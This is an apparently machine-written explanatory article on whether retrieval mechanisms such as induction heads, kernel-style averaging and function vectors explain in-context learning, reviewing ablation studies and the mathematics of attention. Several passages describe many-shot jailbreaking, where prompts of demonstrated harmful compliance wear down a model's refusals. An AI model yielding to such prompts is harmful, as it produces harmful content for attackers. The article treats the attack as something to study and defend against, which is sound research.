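# Does retrieval explain in-context learning and its safety failures?

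## In-context learning and what a retrieval account claims

In-context learning is a change in a language model's behaviour that comes from examples in its prompt, while the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay as they were. It drew wide attention with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. A user writes out a few solved cases of a task, adds an unsolved one, and the model usually completes it in the same manner. A short prompt for labelling the sentiment of sentences might run:

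```
The soup arrived cold → bad
We laughed all evening → good
The waiter ignored us → bad
I would happily go back →
```

A capable model continues with "good". Each solved line is a demonstration, or shot, and the last line is the query. The prompt doesn't name the task, but the words "good" and "bad" reveal it, so experimenters often prefer labels without meaning. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) paired sentences with invented words such as "foo" and "bar". Three models with three to four billion weights learned the pairing, which they could only have got from the prompt.

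In-context learning also makes models vulnerable to an attack called many-shot jailbreaking. A prompt full of examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests can make a model less likely to refuse such requests. A correct explanation of in-context learning should therefore help developers work out which examples are dangerous and how to reduce their effect.

On a retrieval account, the model finds earlier examples similar to the query and copies or averages their answers. "I would happily go back" is more similar to "We laughed all evening" than to either complaint, so the model copies the label "good".

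### Tokens, layers and attention

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds its results to them. The running total at a given position is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, describes it as the channel through which a model's components exchange information.

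Layers contain multi-layer perceptrons, which transform the vector at each position separately, and attention heads, which carry information from one position to another. Retrieval moves an answer from an earlier line to the end of the prompt, so a retrieval account has to attribute that step to the attention heads.

A head multiplies the residual stream at each position by learned matrices, which yields a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. At the final arrow of the sentiment prompt, the head compares its query vector with the key at every position so far and gives position j the weight

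wⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/√d)

Here q·kⱼ is the dot product, which is large when two long vectors point the same way, and d is the number of entries in each vector. This operation, the softmax, ensures that the weights are positive and add up to one. The head then computes the weighted sum Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ, multiplies it by one more matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at the arrow.

Suppose the key at each label token reflects the sentiment of the sentence before it, and the scores q·kⱼ/√d are 2 for "good" and 0 for each "bad". The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 1 and 1. Ignoring the other tokens, "good" gets a weight of 0.79 and the two "bad" labels share the remaining 0.21.

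Real models do something close to this. When Gao and Gao replaced one demonstration's sentence with a sentence of the opposite class, the keys at the label tokens accounted for about four fifths of the effect on the answer. When they swapped the labels but kept the sentences, the values accounted for 86% of the effect in one model, Qwen3-4B.

### Five explanations

Retrieval by copying is based on the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. Literal matching doesn't help with the sentiment prompt, because no sentence in it occurs twice. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, therefore proposed that large models also contain "fuzzy" induction heads, which can match an earlier pattern that only resembles the current one.

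Under retrieval by averaging, the model performs kernel regression. It predicts by averaging known answers, weighting each by how similar its input is to the query. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, write the prediction as Σᵢ yᵢK(x, xᵢ) / Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ), where x is the query, xᵢ and yᵢ are the input and answer of a demonstration, and K measures similarity. Attention has the same form, with exp(q·k/√d) in place of K. Copying is the extreme case in which one weight is far larger than the others.

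A function vector is an internal vector that encodes the demonstrated task and can make the model perform it without demonstrations. *When Context Sticks* (2026) summarises the proposal as saying that a small number of attention heads transport a compact representation of the task. The demonstrations would then establish the task, such as "label the sentiment", and the answer need not come from any particular demonstration.

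On the latent-task account, a model uses the examples in its prompt as evidence about which task or persona, among those it already knows, applies. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) formalises this with Bayes' rule. A task's probability after the examples is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of those examples under that task. If sentiment labelling has a prior probability of 1%, and each example is ten times more likely under it than under the alternatives, its probability rises to about 50% after two examples and 91% after three.

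According to the implicit-gradient account, reading examples acts like a brief fine-tuning on them. Much of the support comes from transformers trained on linear regression. *Context Collapse* (2026) reviews this work and reports that these transformers can emulate gradient descent, the step-by-step error reduction used in training. Han and colleagues object that such set-ups differ greatly from language models trained on ordinary text. Gao and Gao traced how pretrained models label sentences and found a lookup and no step resembling a gradient update.

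Each of these explanations can be right for different networks, or for one network at different times. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, which are random processes where the next state depends only on the current one. A network can do well on this task by copying the statistics of the current sequence. It can also infer which chain produced the sequence and recall that chain's probabilities from its weights, which is latent-task inference. Testing on sequences from a chain outside the training set distinguishes the two strategies, because recall fails there. Networks trained on few chains ended up using recall, while those trained on many developed an induction head. With an intermediate number of chains, the induction head developed first and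 recall later replaced it. Showing that a transformer *can* retrieve is therefore weak evidence about what a given language model does with a given prompt.

### Four commitments

"Retrieval" can stretch to cover nearly any result unless its defenders say beforehand what would count against it. Four commitments make it testable.

On a retrieval account, the examples most similar to the query should affect the answer most. Replacing "We laughed all evening" should change the answer to the sample query more than replacing a complaint does. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) points out that the exponential dot product in attention is one of many possible kernels, each with its own notion of similarity. Researchers therefore have to choose a similarity measure before seeing the results, because otherwise they could call any influential example similar.

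If in-context learning is retrieval, the labels in the examples should carry over to the model's answer even when they are wrong. A lookup weights the examples by their sentences and returns their labels, so if the prompt labelled "We laughed all evening" as "bad", the lookup should return "bad". *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) provides some internal evidence for this. In its experiments, the heads that merge a sentence's content into its label token behaved almost identically with correct and incorrect labels. On the latent-task account, a wrong label is instead evidence that the task may not be the familiar one. Han and colleagues concede that their theory does not explain why models often perform well despite random labels.

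Under a retrieval account, influence should grow with the number of matching examples. A second cheerful demonstration with a score of 2 would raise the combined weight on "good" from 0.79 to 0.88, and later ones would add less. Gao and Gao saw accuracy rise from about 20% with one demonstration per class to 96% with six. But Bayesian updating also produces growth, as the 1% example shows, so growth distinguishes the accounts only if they predict differently shaped curves.

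If a retrieval account is correct, disabling the heads that do the lookup should remove the effect. The usual method is ablation, which means switching off a component, or replacing its output with an average, to see what depends on it. Barez and colleagues define necessity as the share of performance lost when the chosen heads are ablated, and sufficiency as the share that remains when everything else is ablated. They recommend comparing both with the results of the same operation on an equal number of random components, since removing parts of a network may do damage regardless of what those parts do.

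### Measuring the effect of more examples

Accuracy is a coarse measure, especially for responses that start out very unlikely. Researchers often use negative log-likelihood instead, which is minus the logarithm of the probability a model gives to a response. A lower value means the response is more likely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, so a probability of 50% corresponds to 0.69 nats and a probability of 1% to 4.6 nats. The value for a response of several tokens is the sum of the values for its tokens.

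Negative log-likelihood often falls along a power law as demonstrations accumulate. Arora and colleagues give the form C·n⁻ᵅ + K, which they take from earlier work on many-shot jailbreaking. In this formula, n is the number of demonstrations, C sets the starting level, α sets the rate of decline, and K is the floor. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes, with slope −α and intercept log C at n = 1. If K is above zero, the line bends and flattens out.

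Invented numbers show why the difference matters:

| Demonstrations | C = 4, α = ½ | Probability on that curve | C = 8, α = ½ | C = 4, α = ¼ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 nats | 2% | 8 nats | 4 nats |
| 4 | 2 nats | 14% | 4 nats | 2.8 nats |
| 16 | 1 nat | 37% | 2 nats | 2 nats |
| 64 | 0.5 nats | 61% | 1 nat | 1.4 nats |

Doubling C raises the whole line, so the model needs 256 demonstrations instead of 64 to reach 0.5 nats. Halving α instead makes the line shallower, and the model needs 4,096. A safety measure that only raises the intercept makes an attacker write a longer prompt, while one that flattens the slope reduces the effect of each additional example.

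### Four grades of predictive success

An explanation can match a known curve, forecast held-out data, predict the effect of intervening on the model, or predict a phenomenon that nobody had looked for, which is the most demanding test. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) mainly distinguishes between accuracy, which is fit to the data available when the explanation was made, and fruitfulness, which is success on data that was not available then.

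Gao and Gao made an attempt at every grade. They derived a formula from the softmax for how much attention a head should pay to the matching labels, and fitted its constants on prompts with twelve demonstrations. The formula came within 0.1 of the measured attention for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen3-4B. With the same constants, it predicted attention on prompts with one demonstration per class with a median error of 0.07. It failed on prompts with eighteen demonstrations, where the median error was 0.15 and it predicted too much attention for over 90% of heads. The extra matching examples mostly shared a fixed amount of attention, which counts against the simplest version of the third commitment.

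Their interventions had mixed success too. They predicted that disabling the seven heads that contributed most directly to the answer would remove 0.3 to 0.5 nats of a 0.68-nat preference for the correct label. Disabling them removed 0.16 nats, with an uncertainty interval that included zero.

Gao and Gao had more success with a new phenomenon. The pretrained models contained a switch that turned on lookup when some label had occurred twice. Small transformers trained from scratch on the labelling task lacked this switch, and Gao and Gao reasoned that this was because needless lookup had not hurt performance on the training data. They changed the data so that lookup helped only when labels repeated. Four of five training runs learned the new task, and the switch appeared in all four.

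A good fit alone is weak evidence because rival formulas can fit equally well. Arora and colleagues compared four laws on small models trained on synthetic text, scoring each law by its typical error relative to the average value. When they fitted the laws to the whole curve, the errors ranged from 0.0268 to 0.0279, and their own Bayesian law was marginally the worst. When they fitted the laws to the first 5% of each curve and tested them on the rest, the Bayesian law had the lowest error, at 0.049, and the worst law had an error of 0.114.

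Even the better forecast does not show what the heads are doing. Han and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, Bayesian inference over a prompt approaches kernel regression, to within a fixed error, as the number of demonstrations grows. A model that averages answers weighted by similarity could therefore give nearly the same outputs as one that infers the task.

Looking inside a network may not settle which algorithm it uses. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. In one that computed "exclusive or" (true when exactly one of two inputs is true), many different subnetworks reproduced the behaviour without error. Two incompatible algorithms also passed the standard intervention test perfectly. An explanation can therefore pass an intervention test and still describe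 the wrong algorithm, so the most useful tests are those for which rival accounts predict different results. These networks were tiny and their tasks were simple logic, so the result does not show how often the problem arises in a language model.

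## Removing attention heads: copying or a task representation?

Since 2022, researchers have disabled attention heads to test whether in-context learning depends on retrieval. Early results favoured retrieval by copying, and later ones favoured function vectors, which are internal representations of the task. The results differed partly because the researchers measured different things.

### The induction circuit

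If the sequence A B C A B is repeating, the next token is C. A transformer can predict this with two attention heads in different layers.

The head in the earlier layer is a previous-token head. At every position it attends to the token just before and writes a record of that token into the residual stream:

| Position | Token | Record of the previous token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none |
| 2 | B | A |
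| 3 | C | B |
| 4 | A | C |
| 5 | B | A |

The induction head is in a later layer. Its query at position 5 encodes the current token, B, and its keys encode the records. The query therefore matches the key at position 3, where the record is B. If that match scores 4 and the other four positions score 0, the softmax gives position 3 a weight of 0.93. The value vector at position 3 encodes the token C, so the head's output raises the probability of C. Once the model has produced C, the same steps lead to position 4, where the record is C, and raise the probability of A. The circuit can thus repeat a whole passage that has occurred once.

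A single layer of standard attention can't do this, because the records have to exist before the induction head computes its keys. Olsson and colleagues also saw signs of a different mechanism in GPT-2, in which an earlier head finds the previous B and passes on its position, and the induction head attends to the next position.

To find induction heads in a trained model, researchers feed it a string of random tokens twice in a row. A head's prefix-matching score, or induction score, is its average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed the same token in the first. Because the tokens are random, the model can't use grammar or memorised text to predict the second copy.

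### The original case for induction heads

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, including fuzzy ones, produce most in-context learning in large models. They measured in-context learning on ordinary text by comparing the model's loss (its negative log-likelihood) on the 50th token of a document with its loss on the 500th. Later papers call this gap the token-loss difference. The gap is large when a model predicts much better after reading more of the document.

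"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of the context minus the loss on the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this difference jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models formed no induction heads and showed little in-context learning.

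The change in behaviour looked like copying, including the mistakes that copying would cause. On the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter novel, the models became better at completing "Dursleys", which had already appeared. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

To go beyond timing, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that each key blended in the key before it:

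kⱼ ← σ(α)kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))kⱼ₋₁

Here σ(α) is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. At ½, half of the key at C comes from the key for B, so one layer is enough to match on the preceding token. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning too, and deeper models acquired it earlier than usual.

The ablations gave the strongest evidence, but only for small models. In those without multi-layer perceptrons, induction heads accounted for almost all of the token-loss difference. In those with perceptrons, Olsson and colleagues considered the ablations only suggestive of how much induction heads contribute, because perceptrons and heads can interact.

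Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models. Their argument for those models rested on timing, measured at only about 15 points in training, and on individual examples. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head that copied random sequences could also sort phrases such as "April frog" and "blue cherry" by category. At the position where the model had to predict the label, the head placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. Olsson and colleagues also noted that models may be learning to combine heads across layers in general during this part of training, in which case other mechanisms would appear at the same time as induction heads and could explain the results instead.

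### Ablations in larger models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ablated attention heads in two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, and measured accuracy on few-shot tasks, in which the prompt contains a handful of demonstrations. They selected the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and replaced their outputs with averages. As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

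In one task, the model had to label a string of four letters "Foo" if it repeated a pair, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if it was random. With ten demonstrations, Llama-3-8B was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Disabling 1% of its 1,024 heads, or about ten, reduced accuracy to 59.7% when they were induction heads and 85.9% when they were chosen at random. Disabling 3% reduced accuracy to 51.5% for induction heads and 79.7% for random heads.

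Another task required looser matching. The model had to label pairs such as "grape shark" (a fruit and an animal) "Foo", and pairs such as "couch soldier" (furniture and a profession) "Bar". Crosbie and Shutova excluded near-duplicates, so "mango monkey" could not serve as a demonstration for the query "mango shark". With five demonstrations, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 51.6% when 3% of heads were disabled and those were induction heads, and to 78.8% when they were random heads. On a standard sentiment task, disabling 1% of the induction heads made the model do worse with ten demonstrations than with none.

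They also tried a narrower intervention that left the heads on but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. Blocking this attention pattern in 3% of heads brought Llama-3-8B down to 58.7% on the letter-pair task, so most of the damage from ablation came from losing the pattern. In InternLM2-20B, blocking the pattern usually hurt performance more than disabling the heads entirely.

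These effects are large, and the controls are good. But as Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge, a targeted ablation cannot show that induction heads are the only mechanism involved. They also didn't check what else the disabled heads were doing.

### How to extract a function vector

The main rival mechanism, the function vector, came from Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. Their procedure for extracting the vector for a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and inserting it elsewhere has five steps:

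1. Run the model on many prompts that demonstrate the task correctly, and record each attention head's average output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers among the demonstrations, so that the prompt no longer shows a consistent task and the model often fails.
3. While the model processes a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its recorded average. The resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer is the head's score.
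4. Average the scores over many tasks and keep the highest-scoring heads. Add up their average outputs for the task in question. The sum is the function vector.
5. Add this vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers.

In GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, Todd and colleagues kept ten of the 448 heads. They tested the function vectors on six tasks, including opposites, capital cities and English–French translation, using only queries that the model could answer with ten demonstrations. With no demonstrations, GPT-J answered 5.5% of these queries correctly. Inserting the function vector raised this to 57.5%. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the figure rose from 8.2% to 83.8%.

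The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued the sentence "When I think of the word X, it usually means", it gave the opposite of X 0.3% of the time without the vector for opposites and 67.7% of the time with it.

Retrieval doesn't easily explain this result, because the new prompt contains no demonstrations to copy. Retrieval by averaging is even harder to reconcile with it, because kernel regression weights each demonstration according to the query, while a task's function vector is the same for every query. If one fixed vector can restore most of the performance, the model doesn't need to compare the query with individual examples.

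That argument applies only once the vector exists. In a normal prompt, the vector has to come from the demonstrations, and Todd and colleagues found that the ten heads in GPT-J attended mainly to the demonstrated answers. These heads attend much as induction heads do, although some did not show the same pattern on other text with repeated tokens.

### Twelve models and two kinds of head

Inserting a function vector shows that it can produce the behaviour, but testing whether models depend on it requires ablation. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) used ablation to compare the two kinds of head directly in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven from the Pythia family, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B.

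Yin and Steinhardt gave every head two scores. The induction score was the head's attention to the expected token in a sequence of 50 random tokens repeated once. The function-vector score was the rise in the probability of the correct answer in step 3 above, averaged over tasks. They treated the top 2% of heads on each score as induction heads and function-vector heads, respectively.

The sets of induction heads and function-vector heads hardly overlapped. In seven models, no head was in both sets, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. The function-vector heads tended to be in slightly deeper layers. Even so, the two scores were related. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score.

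This correlation complicates ablation, because disabling the heads with the highest induction scores also disables some that carry task information. Yin and Steinhardt first ran the ablation without correcting for this overlap, replacing the outputs of between 1% and 20% of heads with averages. Disabling induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than disabling random heads, as in Crosbie and Shutova's experiments, but less than disabling function-vector heads.

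They then repeated the ablations, but kept the top 2% of function-vector heads when removing induction heads, and vice versa. In models above one billion parameters, removing induction heads now hurt few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially. The gap grew with model size, and in the smallest model the two kinds of head had similar effects.

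Function-vector heads have a built-in advantage in this comparison. Their score measures an effect on few-shot answers, while the induction score measures attention to random tokens, so the function-vector score predicts damage to few-shot accuracy better, as expected. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this advantage by scoring heads on 26 tasks and testing the ablations on 19 others. The advantage also can't explain why the spared induction heads contributed so little to accuracy in the larger models.

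The method works less well on some models. Function-vector scores were very low in Llama 2 7B, and inserting the vector did not restore most of the lost accuracy in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. There is therefore better evidence that both kinds of head matter to different degrees than that "function-vector heads" are a single mechanism. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports that some candidate function-vector heads in three Pythia models push against the correct answer.

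### Why the results disagreed

The biggest reason is the choice of measure. Yin and Steinhardt found that removing function-vector heads affected few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did. When they measured the token-loss difference instead, removing induction heads had the larger effect in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as models grew.

Ordinary documents repeat themselves a great deal. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) found that 31.7% of the tokens in their training text completed a pair of tokens already seen in the same context. A model that can copy will therefore do much better at the 500th token than at the 50th, because more names and phrases recur later in the text. But a head that only copies earlier tokens can't answer a few-shot prompt such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", because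 the answer, "Cairo", does not occur in the prompt.

Şahin and colleagues also calculated the token-loss difference using only tokens that copying could not predict, and the sudden jump during training disappeared. Olsson and colleagues' central metric therefore largely measured copying. Their finding that induction heads account for this metric in small models is correct but narrower than it appeared.

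The choice of measure can't explain Crosbie and Shutova's results, since they used few-shot accuracy too. Yin and Steinhardt attribute the difference to overlap between the two types of head, because Crosbie and Shutova did not exclude function-vector heads from the heads they removed. The experiments that blocked attention don't resolve this, because function-vector heads attend mainly to demonstrated answers, and any among the blocked heads would have lost access to the same information.

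The tasks also differed. A model can learn in training that Cairo is the capital of Egypt, so the demonstrations only have to show that the task is to name capitals. But the label "Foo" for "grape shark" can only come from the prompt. A lookup is a natural way to solve that kind of task, and Gao and Gao found one with invented labels. Retrieval may therefore matter more in Crosbie and Shutova's pattern tasks than in most of Yin and Steinhardt's.

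Other ablations fit this division. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models had to predict sequences of synthetic tokens. Disabling all the induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance and severely impaired a model with 3 billion, while disabling the same number of other heads had little effect. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a classification task in which Llama-3.1-8B had to recognise whether an input followed a pattern. Disabling induction heads made the model miss more of the inputs that followed the pattern, but had mixed effects on those that didn't.

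The main pattern Yin and Steinhardt found also appears in newer models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares a standard transformer with one that gained layers during training and one that runs some of its layers more than once. In all three, disabling function-vector heads harmed few-shot performance more than disabling induction heads did, while the reverse was true for the token-loss difference. The other two models relied on induction heads more than the standard one did, so the balance between the mechanisms depends on architecture as well as size.

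### Retrieving a function

Some tasks use the machinery of induction to carry something other than a token. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave models sums whose answers were all one too high:

```
1+1=3
2+2=5
3+3=
```

A model that has picked up the pattern continues with 7. Ye and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They left out test cases whose correct answer had already appeared as the answer to a demonstration, so copying an earlier answer would always be wrong. All six models learned the task to some extent and improved with more demonstrations. Llama-3 8B and Phi-4 were almost perfect after eight.

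To find the heads responsible, Ye and colleagues ran Gemma-2 9B on off-by-one sums and on correct ones, and swapped internal activations between the two runs. They propose the following explanation. At the equals sign in "1+1=", the model predicts 2, but the next token is 3. At the 3, a previous-token head attends back to the equals sign and encodes the discrepancy. At the last equals sign in the prompt, heads in a later layer, which they call function-induction heads, attend to the earlier answers, retrieve the discrepancy and shift the model's prediction from 6 to 7.

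As in the sequence A B C A B, a previous-token head stores information at the right position and a later head fetches it. Here, the later head fetches the instruction to add one instead of the token C.

With 16 demonstrations and single-digit numbers, Gemma-2 9B solved 86% of the off-by-one sums. Ye and colleagues then replaced the outputs of six function-induction heads with the outputs those heads produce on correct sums. Accuracy fell to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary answer every time. Doing the same to six random heads had little effect. Because the replacement outputs came from ordinary addition, they may have pushed the model towards the ordinary answer as well as removing information. A second experiment supports the explanation independently. Ye and colleagues added the outputs of nine heads to a prompt such as "2=2, 3=", for which the expected answer is 3, and the model shifted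 towards 4.

Several heads together produced "add one", and no single head contained the whole instruction. One raised the probability of the number that is one more than the input, another lowered the probability of the input itself, and another raised the probability of all larger digits.

In Llama 2 7B, the function-induction heads were in layers 29 to 31, whereas Todd and colleagues' function-vector heads were all before layer 20. Lists of function-vector heads therefore miss some of the heads that carry task information. Ye and colleagues suggest that the model uses the late heads when a task has several steps and it carries out the last of them in its late layers.

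Whether this counts as retrieval depends on the definition. The attention pattern is a lookup, but the heads do not copy or average the demonstrated answers. Copying would give 3 or 5, and averaging would give a number in between.

### Training with less copying, and with more

Ablating heads in a finished model doesn't show whether the model needed induction heads to develop its other abilities. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight checkpoints from the training of each Pythia model and found that induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many of the eventual function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training that later declined, and no heads changed in the opposite direction.

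Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads, and that models replace the simple mechanism once they have learned the better one. They concede that some function-vector heads never had a high induction score. They also consider that these heads may combine induction with something else, in which case their induction scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied. They propose testing the conjecture by removing induction heads during training.

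Şahin and colleagues came close to doing so. They trained two models with one billion parameters on the same text. For one, they ignored the loss on every token that completed an already seen pair, so it gained nothing by learning to copy. By the end of training, this model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Only one of its 128 heads had a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Ignoring the loss on the same number of randomly chosen tokens left copying intact when they checked after 5,000 steps, so the reduced training signal was not the cause.

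The model with suppressed copying did badly at tasks that require copying, and about as well as the ordinary one at tasks that require a new answer:

| Task, with five demonstrations | Ordinary training | Copying suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the first of three words | 94.9% | 19.1% |
| Average of 34 tasks that call for a new answer | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same 34, correct answer absent from the demonstrations | 15.1% | 22.1% |
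| Four of the 34: opposites, synonyms, plurals and past tenses | 30.3% | 39.8% |
| One of the 34: sentiment labels | 64.6% | 17.4% |
| Sentiment labels, correct label absent from the demonstrations | 2.7% | 36.8% |

In the sentiment task, the ordinary model almost never produced the correct label when it was missing from the demonstrations. This shows that an ordinary model can depend heavily on copying even when the task is not explicitly about copying.

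Part of the other model's advantage in that situation is probably artificial. Its training counted only tokens that didn't complete a pair seen before, so it could learn that a repeated continuation is wrong. Of its ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six lowered the probability of the token they should have copied. Such a model will tend to avoid labels already in the prompt, which helps when the experimenters have kept the correct label out of it. Tasks such as producing opposites or plurals give a fairer comparison, because their answers rarely occur among the demonstrations, and removing the few that do made almost no difference to either model's score. The model with suppressed copying was clearly better at these tasks.

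Function-vector heads formed in this model too, and disabling them reduced its performance on tasks that call for a new answer. Function-vector heads can therefore form without a strong and sudden rise of induction heads. A weaker version of Yin and Steinhardt's conjecture could still hold, because the model retained some prefix matching. The models were also small, and both scored under 10% on translation. Şahin and colleagues saw similar trends at 2.8 billion parameters.

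They had first tried to suppress induction by penalising the attention pattern. This lowered the prefix-matching scores, but the model learned to fetch the same information from a neighbouring position and kept copying. A model can therefore have low scores and still copy, which is a weakness in every study that uses this score to identify induction heads.

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, did the reverse by giving models extra practice at copying. They mixed random strings of 20 tokens, each followed by its own repeat, into the training text of models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, keeping the amount of computation the same. At the two smaller sizes, induction heads appeared in earlier layers. Few-shot performance did not consistently improve. At one billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did best on 19 simple few-shot tasks.

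Disabling the top 2% of induction heads in each layer of that model reduced its score on these tasks by 19.5%, compared with 4.0% for random heads. The drop was 14.5% in the model trained to copy forwards. Sabry and Belz conclude that such extra training can make induction more visible without making the model depend on it more. They did not exclude function-vector heads from the heads they disabled, so losing those may have caused some of the drop. The strings used for the extra training also replaced natural text, which could have cancelled out a small benefit.

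### Which retrieval claims survive

Copying remains the best explanation when the answer is in the prompt and the model has no other way of knowing it. It explains how models continue repeated sequences and contributes to how they learn arbitrary labels. Models may also fall back on copying when they can't do anything better.

Yang, Guo and colleagues tested this with invented words in *From Copying to Composition* (2026). A prompt might define the ending "-or" for "big", "-il" for "small", "-um" for "one" and "-nak" for "many". It then shows three of the four combinations, including "big one zud = zud-or-um", and asks for "big many wug". The rule gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the ending of the closest example gives "wug-or-um". Of 17 models, six clearly preferred the copied answer, eight clearly preferred the correct one, and three were in between. Model size did not determine the preference,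 since Pythia-12B copied while Qwen3-1.7B, with about a seventh as many parameters, applied the rule.

Most of the models Yin and Steinhardt studied came from the Pythia family, in which function-vector heads matter most for familiar tasks. But on a new task that requires combining two rules, Pythia models copy the nearest example. The same model can therefore fit a retrieval account on one prompt and a function-vector account on another.

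Yang and colleagues also trained a small model with a penalty that stopped ten copying heads from attending to the misleading ending. The model still never produced the correct word. Turning off retrieval does not give a model the ability to apply the rule. Similarly, Şahin and colleagues' model did not need strong copying to find opposites and plurals.

The broad 2022 claim that induction heads produce most in-context learning in large models does not hold if in-context learning means few-shot accuracy on tasks with new answers. It is still plausible in its original form, as a claim about token-loss difference. Yin and Steinhardt's comparison stops at 7 billion parameters, far below the largest current models, but the trend up to that size is evidence against the induction-head explanation.

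The experiments provide weaker evidence about retrieval by averaging. Prefix-matching scores identify heads that match identical tokens, so a head that compares meanings could score poorly and still look up labels. Function vectors are evidence against averaging for tasks such as opposites and capitals, where one fixed vector works for every query. They don't rule it out for arbitrary labels, where the answer depends on which demonstrations the query resembles.

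Many-shot jailbreaking combines the two situations. The prompt does not contain the answer to the attacker's harmful question. The model could copy the compliant opening words that every demonstration shares, but the content of the answer has to come from its weights. A retrieval account of the attack therefore has to explain how copying a few words, or averaging over earlier examples of compliance, leads the model to write the rest.

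## Which examples are chosen, and in what order

If a model averages the demonstrated answers, weighting each by its similarity to the query, its output should depend heavily on which demonstrations are chosen but not on their order. Experiments since 2021 have found that the choice does matter, at least in classification, but that order often matters about as much.

### From attention to a weighted average

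Before its final matrix, an attention head computes the weighted sum Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ. With the softmax weights written out, this is

Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d) vⱼ / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/√d)

Suppose that the head attends only to the label tokens, one per demonstration. Suppose also that the query vector q encodes the new input x, each key kⱼ encodes the demonstrated input xⱼ, and each value vⱼ encodes the label yⱼ. If K(x, xⱼ) stands for exp(q·kⱼ/√d), the head's output is

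ŷ = Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ) yⱼ / Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

Statisticians call this formula the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, after two 1964 papers, and use it to estimate an unknown function from scattered measurements. In classification, yⱼ is a list with a 1 for the demonstrated label and a 0 for every other label, so ŷ lists each label's share of the total weight.

A common choice of kernel in statistics is the Gaussian, exp(−‖x − xⱼ‖²/h²), where the bandwidth h determines how quickly influence fades with distance. Attention comes close to this. Because ‖q − k‖² = ‖q‖² + ‖k‖² − 2q·k,

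exp(q·kⱼ/√d) = exp(−‖q − kⱼ‖²/(2√d)) × exp(‖q‖²/(2√d)) × exp(‖kⱼ‖²/(2√d))

The factor that contains only q is the same for every demonstration, so it cancels. If all the keys have the same length, the last factor cancels too, and the head computes a Gaussian average with h² = 2√d. If the lengths differ, demonstrations with longer keys get extra weight.

A small example shows how the weights behave. Three demonstrations have similarity scores (the values of q·k/√d) of 2, 1 and 0:

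| Demonstrated label | Score | Exponential of the score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| bad | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| bad | 0 | 1 | 0.09 |

The prediction is "good", even though two of the three labels are "bad".

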